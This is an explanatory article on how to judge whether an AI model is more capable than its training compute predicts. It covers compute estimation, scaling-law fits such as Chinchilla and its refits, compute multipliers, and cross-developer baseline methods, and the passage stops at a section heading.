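# How capable should an AI model be for the compute used to train it?

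## What does it mean to say that a model is better than its training compute allows?

An AI model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Models with more training compute tend to perform better, regularly enough that researchers can estimate how capable a model should be for a given amount of compute. That expected capability is the model's baseline, and a model is "better than its training compute allows" when it exceeds this baseline. The word "allows" is a little misleading, because the baseline describes what other models have achieved and isn't a physical limit on new ones.

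The question usually comes up when a lab with little known compute, lately most often a Chinese one, releases a strong model. One explanation is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In April 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios said that distillation lets foreign developers appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation and argued that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million left out the data it had acquired this way, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* recounts. China's foreign ministry called the charges groundless. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, quotes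 an analyst who instead credits cheaper methods of computation that Chinese labs found because chips were scarce. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists smuggled compute as another possible explanation, alongside distillation and espionage. Choosing between these explanations first requires a baseline, to measure whether there is a gap to explain.

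### Counting the compute

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures the speed of a chip. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its database to pass 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers often keep the total to themselves, so outsiders work it out from two numbers that are easier to come by. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model that training sets. The other is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. For most language models

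C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from a simple count that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Training then needs a backward pass, in which the computer works out how to adjust each parameter so as to reduce the error, and this costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP.

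The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8·10⁹ × 3.3·10¹² ≈ 7.5·10²² FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so N should include only the active parameters, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* points out. Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they actually reach, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50% for large training runs.

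Training has two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. In post-training, its developer trains it further on instructions, human feedback and reasoning tasks. Most published compute figures cover only or mainly pre-training. This omission mattered less when post-training used little compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, found that the fine-tuning behind the improvements they surveyed typically took less than 1% as much compute as the original training. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used. The usual compute figure therefore accounts for less of a model's capability than it once did.

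### Measuring the capability

The most direct measure of what pre-training achieves is the loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions. The error for each token in a test text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, and a formula fitted to this trend is called a scaling law.

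Loss is poorly suited to comparing models from different developers, though, because it depends on the test text and on how each developer splits text into tokens. Few users care about loss itself. Comparisons across companies mostly use the percentage a model gets right on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks.

Raw scores need to be corrected for guessing. On a test with four options per question, a model that has learned nothing will score about 25%. The corrected score is p = (s − g)/(1 − g), where s is the raw score and g is the chance level. A raw score of 40% on this test becomes 20%, and a score at chance level becomes zero. All the scores in the examples below are corrected this way.

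Researchers plot these scores against compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. They do this partly because compute varies so widely between models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models, and those at the 95th percentile of compute had used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. On an ordinary axis that put the former a metre from the origin, the latter would be less than a millimetre from it. Researchers also use a logarithmic axis because progress depends on the factor by which compute grows, rather than the amount added. An extra 10²² FLOP doubles a training run of 10²² FLOP but makes no visible difference to a run of 10²⁶.

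Even on this axis, the points form a stretched S rather than a straight line. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) adopts this pattern from earlier studies and builds on it. Models trained with too little compute score no better than chance. As compute increases, scores climb, steeply in the middle, then level off near 100% because there is little left to gain.

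An S-shaped curve is awkward to work with because the effect of more compute depends on where a model sits on it. Researchers therefore usually replace the score p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 90% has 2.20, and a score of 10% has −2.20. This transformation stretches both ends of the scale and turns an S of the standard (logistic) shape into a straight line. Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0% or 100%, so a model at chance level needs separate treatment. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects, Mertens and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, for models of the same period and developer. That increase would raise a score of 10% to about 20%, 50% to 69%, and 90% to only 95%.

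### From a gap in scores to a compute multiplier

Write the baseline as a straight line:

expected log-odds = a + b × log₁₀(C)

Here b is the rise in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. A model's residual, r, is its actual log-odds minus its expected log-odds. A positive residual means the model did better than the baseline.

A residual of 0.4 means little to most people, and it is hard to compare across benchmarks. So it is common to restate it as an amount of compute, by asking how much an ordinary model, one exactly on the line, would need to get the same result. Call that amount C′. Then

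a + b × log₁₀(C′) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + r

The a cancels, which leaves log₁₀(C′/C) = r/b, and therefore

compute multiplier = C′/C = 10^(r/b)

Mertens and colleagues use this formula, which gives a multiplier below one when the residual is negative. Davidson and colleagues had earlier called the same ratio the "compute-equivalent gain" and used it to compare improvements measured on different tests.

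In an invented example, the baseline for a benchmark passes through 50% at 10²⁴ FLOP, with a slope of b = 0.8. A new model trained with the same compute scores 60%. Its log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, while the baseline's are 0, so r = 0.41 and the multiplier is 10^(0.41/0.8), or about 3.2. The model therefore performs like an ordinary one trained with about 3.2·10²⁴ FLOP.

A difference of ten percentage points does not always correspond to a 3.2-fold difference in compute. The table repeats the calculation for higher scores and for a benchmark on which compute helps half as much.

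| Baseline score | Actual score | Residual r | Multiplier if b = 0.8 | Multiplier if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.54 | 4.7 | 22 |
| 85% | 95% | 1.21 | 33 | about 1,060 |

The gap is ten points in every row, but the curve of score against compute is flatter in some rows than in others, either because the score is near its ceiling or because the slope b is low. Where the curve is flat, an ordinary model would need far more compute to gain ten points, so anything else that adds ten points looks very valuable. Flatness also magnifies small errors in the score. If the last model's true score were 93% rather than 95%, its multiplier at b = 0.8 would drop from 33 to about 12.

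Slopes do differ this much in real data. Mertens and colleagues split 122 models from major developers at the median training compute and found a slope of 1.10 in the smaller half and 0.47 in the larger. The residual of 0.41 from the invented case would translate to a multiplier of 2.3 among the smaller models and 7.4 among the larger ones. So a figure such as "seven times more efficient" is hard to interpret without knowing the slope used to calculate it.

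The formula also assumes that a better method shifts the line sideways by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) instead treats the multiplier as a function of compute, so each figure holds only at the scale where it was measured. The paper compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's advantage in this comparison grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3·10¹⁶ FLOP.

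A residual is whatever the baseline leaves unexplained. It can include the effects of better data, a stronger teacher model, training aimed at the test, luck and any undeclared compute, so a multiplier of 10 alone can't show that a developer secretly used ten times the compute it declared.

### The choices behind a baseline

The formula does not specify a and b, so they have to be estimated from other models. Whoever chooses those models and decides how to draw the line settles much of the answer before looking at the model in question. People who quote a baseline do not always state these choices.

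A claim that a model is better than its training compute allows compares it with a trend line drawn through a chosen set of models. Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family, meaning models of different sizes built with the same recipe, capability rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. A line can compare a new model with others in its family or, if drawn through many developers' models, with the field as a whole.

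They have also decided whether the line describes typical models or the best ones. An ordinary regression line runs through the middle of the points, so roughly half of all models will beat it, and doing so is unremarkable. A capability boundary is a curve that nearly all models trained with a given amount of compute fall below, such as the 98th percentile of scores. A model can be well above the regression line and still be well below the capability boundary.

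A model's residual also depends on which compute is counted. For the legal thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the European Commission tells developers to include the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded, but lets them leave out the compute used to train the parent model in distillation. Epoch AI notes that common practice also leaves out the parent's compute. This can make a large difference. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of its teacher's training compute. Much of a surprising residual may therefore come from compute that someone else used.

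A baseline also depends on its date, because methods and data improve. Mertens and colleagues estimate that models from late 2022 and 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the MMLU-Pro performance of models from late 2024 and early 2025. An average model from early 2025, measured against the older baseline, would therefore have a multiplier of 7.5 even if its developer had done nothing unusual.

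Finally, a baseline is specific to a task. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the same calculation by Mertens and colleagues gives 11 instead of 7.5. The difference between tasks can be much larger. Davidson and colleagues calculated multipliers for InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on examples of people following instructions and on human preferences. The multiplier was above 3,900 for following instructions, but there was no gain on many standard language benchmarks.

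## What can one developer predict from its own smaller models?

Before a developer starts an expensive training run, it can train a series of much smaller models with the same design, mix of training data and rules for setting up the training. It then fits a curve to their results and extends it to the planned size. This is the strictest kind of baseline because only scale changes along the curve, so if the large model beats the prediction, better data or a better design can't be the reason.

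### From compute to loss

Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that a language model's loss falls as a power law in its size, so each doubling in size shrinks the loss by about the same proportion. They concluded that a developer with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice and trained most of the largest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

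In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

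Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Kaplan and colleagues' error partly to the learning rate, which sets how strongly each training step changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made models trained on less data look worse than they needed to be. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) summarises later work that also traced the error to how parameters were counted and how the runs were tuned. These choices matter most in small models, so they can change the shape of the whole curve.

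Hoffmann and colleagues described their results with a formula that is still the usual starting point:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no one can predict text perfectly. The second term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the third is the added loss from having finite data. The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

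To get a loss from compute alone, one also has to fix the ratio of tokens to parameters. Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the rule C ≈ 6ND becomes C ≈ 120N², so 10²⁴ FLOP pays for about 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens. The formula then gives

L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.15 = 1.92

With 10²⁵ FLOP, the model has about 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion tokens, and

L = 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.11 = 1.85

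Ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 0.07, because most of what is left is E, which no amount of compute removes.

These coefficients were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 of the original runs from a figure and found that the published formula did not fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the coefficients too heavily, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer. Their formula also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had used 20 for Chinchilla and their other two methods supported that choice. The refitted formula gives about 20, with much wider error bars. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the original margin of error on one exponent was so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. *Automated High-Precision Extraction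 and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) confirmed from the same published data that the margin should have been more than forty times wider, though the advice to scale parameters and data together held up.

The coefficients also depend on the training text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to training runs on C4, a collection of web pages, and got a third set of coefficients. The table gives the loss each set predicts with 20 tokens per parameter.

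| Fit | E | A | α | B | β | Loss at 10²⁴ FLOP | Loss at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 406 | 0.34 | 411 | 0.28 | 1.92 | 1.85 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit of the same runs | 1.82 | 482 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, runs on C4 | 1.87 | 521 | 0.353 | 1,488 | 0.353 | 2.01 | 1.96 |

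The third row isn't comparable with the others because it gives the loss on different text. The first two rows are meant to describe the same experiments, and their losses at 10²⁴ FLOP differ by only 0.04. But the curve is so flat here that 0.04 corresponds to a large difference in compute. The published coefficients give a loss of 1.92 at 10²⁴ FLOP, while on the refitted curve a model would need about 7·10²⁴ FLOP to reach that loss. A fitting error alone can therefore look like a sevenfold difference in efficiency.

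The loss a model reaches with a given amount of compute also depends on its ratio of training tokens to parameters. Developers often train a model that is smaller than the compute-optimal size on more tokens, because a smaller model takes less compute to run. By the refitted formula, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at 200 tokens per parameter has a loss of 1.97. A model trained at 20 tokens per parameter would reach the same loss with about 60% of the compute. The model trained at 200 tokens per parameter therefore looks inefficient on a plot of loss against training compute, even though its developer made a sensible trade.

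### How far the curve can be extended

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula describes the full set of original runs well. But when the formula was fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicted the larger ones less accurately as the gap in compute grew.

One reason is that very different coefficients can fit the same small runs about equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to each of four published sets of training runs using the standard procedure. They then searched for other coefficients that fitted at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of this difference arose because the standard procedure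 didn't find the best fit. But in an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

The Marin project's forecast for its Delphi models, however, was impressively accurate. Delphi is a set of open models trained by a single recipe, at budgets from 3·10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The team published its forecast for the largest model in advance, using runs of up to 3·10²⁰ FLOP. According to the model card for Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the forecast loss was within 0.2% of the actual loss, although the largest model used roughly 300 times the compute of the largest run behind the forecast. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, a 0.2% error in loss at 10²³ FLOP is equivalent to about 11% more or less compute. If forecasts are this accurate, even a compute multiplier of 1.5 would be large enough to need an explanation.

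Clean data alone didn't make the forecasts accurate. *Meta Models* (2026) compared forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs. The team's own forecast missed by 0.018 on average, while a plain Chinchilla fit to the smaller runs missed by 0.149, about eight times as much. So a baseline fitted to runs that share a training recipe can be very precise, but one good forecast doesn't show that another team's fit to different runs will be.

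The small runs also need careful tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, varying the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could estimate it accurately. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings, so if a developer tunes them badly, they perform worse than they should and the fitted curve is wrong. Even with good tuning, independent samples of runs gave very different estimates of E, the term that dominates once the curve is extended far enough.

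### From loss to a benchmark score

A developer can forecast a model's loss accurately and still not know how many questions the model will answer correctly. The usual method is a two-stage forecast, in which the developer predicts the loss from compute and then predicts accuracy from that loss.

Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives a well-known example of predicting benchmark accuracy in two stages. Meta first fitted a straight line between the training compute of its small models and their loss on the benchmark's correct answers, which is higher when a model assigns those answers a lower probability. It then fitted an S-shaped curve between this loss and accuracy, using both the small models and the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. Meta showed the result for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

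Predicting loss first, and then accuracy from loss, is useful because small models give so little information about accuracy. The Delphi team notes that below about 10²¹ FLOP its models score near chance on the benchmarks, even while the probabilities they give to correct answers improve smoothly. A developer can therefore fit a curve to the probabilities, whereas one fitted to the scores would be flat. Stronger models from other developers can then be used to relate loss to accuracy, on the assumption that this relationship is the same for the developer's own models.

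Errors also grow between the stages. As an invented example, suppose the second stage predicts a score of 50% when a model's loss on the correct answers is 0.80, and each fall of 0.1 in the loss adds 1 to the log-odds. If the first stage predicts a loss of 0.80 but the true value is 0.75, the model scores 62% instead of 50%. On a benchmark where tenfold compute adds 0.8 to the log-odds, this 12-point forecasting error would look like a compute multiplier of 4.2. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found the same problem when it tested a two-stage forecast on the Delphi models. The S-curve fitted well, but the first stage became inaccurate when there were enough larger models to predict, and even small errors there caused large errors in accuracy.

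### Predicting the score directly

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether. Working at Apple, they propose that for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests, C is training compute, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. (This A and α are unrelated to the ones in the loss formula.) As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and accuracy approaches 100%.

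Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP scores 50% on an invented benchmark with α = 0.2, so −ln Q is 0.69. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln Q by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, so the score rises to 65% at 10²² FLOP and 76% at 10²³. With less compute, it falls to 33% at 10²⁰ and 18% at 10¹⁹. This curve is also S-shaped, but it isn't the logistic curve, which becomes a straight line when scores are converted to log-odds.

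Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. They fitted the formula to runs between 3·10¹⁸ and 6·10²¹ FLOP, leaving out scores less than 5 points above chance because these were noisy. They then used it to predict the scores of larger models they had held back. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). In the invented example, a 2-point error around a score of 65% would correspond to a factor of about 1.4 in compute.

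They also compared their formula with two-stage forecasts on the same models. The direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and the two-stage versions by 4.4 and 4.7. They attribute the difference to first-stage errors that the second stage amplifies. The paper presents these figures as averages over all its benchmarks, but they match its separate results for just five, all multiple-choice, so the comparison is weak evidence about mathematics or programming. A more careful choice of the intermediate measure might also narrow the gap. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tried to predict a single 7-billion-parameter model's later ARC Challenge scores from earlier in its training. Forecasts based on loss had typical errors of 7 and 13 points, depending on the curve used, and a forecast based on a different proxy was off by about 2.

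A bigger reservation about the direct method is that it was tested over a short extrapolation. The largest held-out model had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest one used for fitting, compared with about 300 times for the Delphi loss forecast. Marin Community also forecasts benchmark scores for Delphi by the two-stage route, but its model card gives an accuracy figure only for the loss, so the 0.2% can't be assumed to hold for the scores.

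### Do benchmark scores scale predictably at all?

Some researchers doubt that performance on a task usually follows a predictable curve as models scale. Lourie and colleagues cite their 2025 study, which found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks, models stay at chance and then improve abruptly. On others, they get worse with scale, or get worse before they get better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes tasks on which performance levels off or declines even as the loss keeps falling smoothly.

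Part of the trouble is how tests are scored. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2024 that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 30%. The model now gets the question right if the most likely wrong answer rises from 25% to 28%, but still gets it wrong if that answer rises to 35%. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases, so a curve based on it can't be used to predict which will happen. Averaging over many questions smooths this out only if the probabilities of the wrong answers change in a regular way. Schaeffer and colleagues proposed measuring the probabilities instead of the final marks, but Lourie and colleagues read the literature as showing that better metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it.

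Krajewski and colleagues reply that the unreliability has been overstated. Their results show that a useful set of popular benchmarks can follow a simple curve over a modest range, once models are clearly above chance. But they say the forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks, and hold only for a given data mix. Scores on tests that combine several kinds of question may still change in steps. The twelve benchmarks they studied are also a poor guide to what proportion of all tasks behave this way, so I would not read the study as refuting the 39%.

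Another response is to replace the single formula with a neural network. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* trained one to predict a model's future scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for logistic curves. The simple curves evidently miss some regularity, though this method requires some of the model's earlier results before it can predict later ones.

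Lourie and colleagues prefer to compare models by loss. They rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data and with equal loss have similar capabilities, even when they differ in size and design. A developer can therefore learn which of two designs is more efficient without forecasting benchmark scores, but only if both are trained on the same data.

### Why the curve does not carry over to another lab

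Training data nearly always differ between labs, which makes their models harder to compare. Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same setup but trained the models only on C4 web text. Scores on general questions still followed regular curves, while scores on programming and mathematics stayed near chance. A lab that had trained only on C4 would find the original models astonishingly good at mathematics for their compute, because it would not have seen the effect of making mathematics a tenth of the training data. Model design also matters, and its effect can vary with compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) projects that one design change is equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

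Most of these curves also describe models straight after pre-training, but the models people argue about in public have nearly always been post-trained too. Krajewski and colleagues warn that post-training can change the scores, and *Hinted Scaling Laws* found that loss followed compute much less cleanly in post-trained model families than in Delphi.

An outsider could in principle fit a separate curve for each lab, but would need results from that lab's small runs. In *Sloth*, Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024) explain that a single scaling law usually fails across model families, while a law for one family requires several models of increasing size. Labs rarely publish their small experiments and often release only a handful of model sizes. Ruan and colleagues note that researchers commonly have to fit such curves to three to five models. The Chinchilla formula has five coefficients,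 so fitting it to that few points would be close to guesswork.

Even with a complete set of small runs, a lab's own curve can show that its largest model departed from the pattern of the smaller ones, but not that they all share an advantage, because the baseline already includes it. If a lab distilled all its models from the same stronger teacher, the small ones would benefit along with the large one, and the large one could land exactly on the curve. The same is true if all the models share unusually good data or a secret improvement in method.

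## How is a curve drawn through models from many developers?

To find out whether a whole lab has an advantage, an outsider has to compare its models with those of other labs. The usual method is to collect released models, find a compute figure and a benchmark score for each, and fit a curve to the points. Researchers call this approach observational because nobody trains a model for it. It is cheap, and it covers a much wider range of compute than one lab's experiments. But the models also differ in data, design and date, and some of these differences can affect the curve.

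### One curve for every developer

An early example is Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), which later papers cite as Owen. It covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, with scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied language tasks. The largest models used about 100,000 times as much compute as the smallest.

Owen first adjusted the compute figures for models whose ratio of tokens to parameters wasn't compute-optimal. Owen used a scaling law to calculate each model's loss from its numbers of parameters and tokens, then calculated how much compute a model with the optimal ratio would need to reach that loss. This adjustment doesn't correct for other differences between developers, such as data quality, because the scaling law gives the same loss for any two models with the same numbers of parameters and tokens.

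Owen then fitted curves relating this adjusted compute to benchmark scores. The S-shaped logistic curve was the most accurate, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). To test it, Owen left out the models with the most compute, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the missing scores. For whole benchmarks, predictions across a tenfold rise in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average.

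Near a score of 50%, a 6-point difference in score corresponds to a compute multiplier of 2.0 if the slope b is 0.8, and 4.0 if b is 0.4. So a model that seems twice as compute-efficient as expected may still be within this method's usual forecasting error of the curve.

The errors grew as Owen predicted further ahead, and the method worked poorly when all the models in the fit were weak, because they had not yet reached the steep part of the S-shaped curve. Owen's central forecast was that models would pass the human level of 80% on BIG-Bench at about 6·10²⁵ FLOP of adjusted compute. For a 90% chance of reaching that level, Owen estimated that they would need 5·10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times as much.

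Scores on single tasks were harder to predict than scores on whole benchmarks. The error was below 10% for over half of the tasks but far larger for some, especially those scored by multiple choice. Averaging over many tasks evens out some of these errors, so a baseline for a broad benchmark is more reliable than one for a narrow test.

### A separate line for each family

Ruan and colleagues started from the objection that a single curve for all models ignores differences in how model families use compute. They collected 77 base models (models without post-training) from 21 families. Their method has three steps.

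Ruan and colleagues first used principal component analysis to reduce each model's scores on eight benchmarks to a few capability measures. This technique finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first of these components captured nearly 80% of the variation. They interpreted it as general capability because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second gives most weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Together the three captured about 97% of the variation.

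The next step relates capability to compute within each family:

capability = ν + θ × log(C)

C is training compute, as before, and each family has its own intercept ν and slope θ. For the first component, compute accounted for over 90% of the variation within every family (R² > 0.9). This is easier to achieve than it sounds, because the average family had fewer than four models and a straight line often fits so few points well.

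Finally, they predicted the score on another task by setting its log-odds equal to a weighted sum of the capability measures, using the same relationship for all families. For a single family, the three steps give the familiar baseline, in which log-odds rise linearly with log compute, but each family now has its own a and b.

The method also produces a version of the compute multiplier. Ruan and colleagues define a model's equivalent FLOP as the FLOP that a model in a reference family would need to match it. They use Llama 2 as the reference, so a model's multiplier is its Llama 2-equivalent FLOP divided by the compute used to train it.

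The researchers tested the method by fitting it to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2-7B (8.4·10²² FLOP) and predicting the scores of the other 30. Some of the test tasks, such as unscrambling words, were thought to show sudden, unpredictable jumps in performance. Predictions from the capability measures were accurate, with much smaller errors than predictions from compute alone. The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and later found that they worked well on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B.

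The method predicts how a model does on a new task from the model's scores on standard benchmarks, so it does not forecast capability from compute. For a compute baseline, the more relevant result is Ruan and colleagues' comparison with predictions from compute alone. A single curve across model families predicted badly in that case, which they attributed to the families' different efficiencies.

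Microsoft's Phi models stood out as much more capable than others with the same training compute. Ruan and colleagues think this is probably because Phi's developers used other models to generate training text, and the compute for that is not counted in Phi's total.

### What a shared curve averages over

If families really differ in slope and intercept, a single curve describes a mixture of them. The table shows two invented families on an arbitrary capability scale. Both have models at the same three levels of compute, so the shared line runs halfway between them.

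| Training compute | Family A | Family B | Shared line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

Family A's largest model is exactly on the trend of the family's smaller models. Its compute multiplier is 2.2 relative to the shared line, but 10 relative to family B, because B would need 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a capability of 2.0. Family A would need 3.2·10²³ FLOP to match B's largest model, which makes A only 3.2 times as efficient in that comparison. All of these figures are correct, but they use different reference points. At 10²² FLOP, B is the more efficient family.

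A shared curve can also hide most of a developer's advantage. Suppose one developer trains models with 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, which reach capabilities of 0 and 0.5. A second developer, with better methods and more money, trains models with 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, which reach 1.5 and 2.0. In both families, ten times the compute adds 0.5. The first developer would have reached only 1.0 with 10²⁴ FLOP, so the second has an advantage worth ten times the compute. But the best straight line through all four points rises by 0.7 for each tenfold increase in compute and passes within 0.15 of each point. Measured against this line, the second developer's models have multipliers of only 1.6 and 0.85, because the fit attributes most of the effect of the better methods to compute.

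This happens in real data because developers with the most compute also tend to adopt new methods early. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that compute and algorithms have improved together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributed. They estimate the effect of compute only within families of models that share a training recipe. When the developers with the most compute also have the best methods, the slope of a shared curve is more likely to be too steep than too shallow.

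### Allowing for differences between families

Giving every family its own slope and intercept avoids this problem, but many families have too few models to estimate both. Researchers have since tried several compromises.

#### A shared slope with separate intercepts

In Sloth, the method of Maia Polo and colleagues, each skill depends on model size and training data through

skill = α + β₁ log(N) + β₂ log(D) + β₃ log(N) log(D)

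In Sloth, all model families share the same slopes, and only the intercept α differs between them. The intercept measures how efficiently a family turns resources into skill, and it reflects everything else the family's models share, such as data quality and post-training. Because the slopes are shared, one model is enough to estimate a new family's intercept. Sloth also treats parameters and tokens as separate inputs, whereas a formula based only on compute treats a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for longer as equivalent if they used the same compute.

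Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks. They fitted it to data from the smallest model of a family and from models in other families, then predicted the performance of the family's larger models. Its errors were often lower than those of the alternatives, including a single compute curve like Owen's. The gain varied by benchmark. On some, a version of Sloth without separate intercepts did about as well as the full one, which suggests that differences between families matter less on those benchmarks.

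#### Families as draws from a distribution

In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to 285 models from 170 families. They count a base model and its post-trained version as separate families, so most families have only one or two members. One score is weak evidence of a family's efficiency, so they assume that family efficiencies follow a bell-shaped distribution, which they estimate from all the models together. If a family's only model does unusually well, the method attributes part of the result to the family and part to chance.

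They describe each model by four skills: mathematics, instruction following, common sense and logical reasoning. They estimate that mathematical skill responds more strongly to the number of training tokens than to the number of parameters, while common sense responds more strongly to the number of parameters. Two models with the same training compute, as measured by 6ND, can therefore have different expected scores on the same test.

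Cai and colleagues improve on Sloth mainly by adding a margin of error. They calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain a new model's score 95% of the time. They tested the intervals on larger models left out of the fit, which still included smaller models from the same families, and nearly all the intervals contained the actual scores. Most intervals were narrow, but they were wide on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about stories. Scores on both don't rise cleanly with model size. The width came mainly from scatter in the scores, so adding more models to the fit would not narrow the intervals much.

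#### Data and design as predictors

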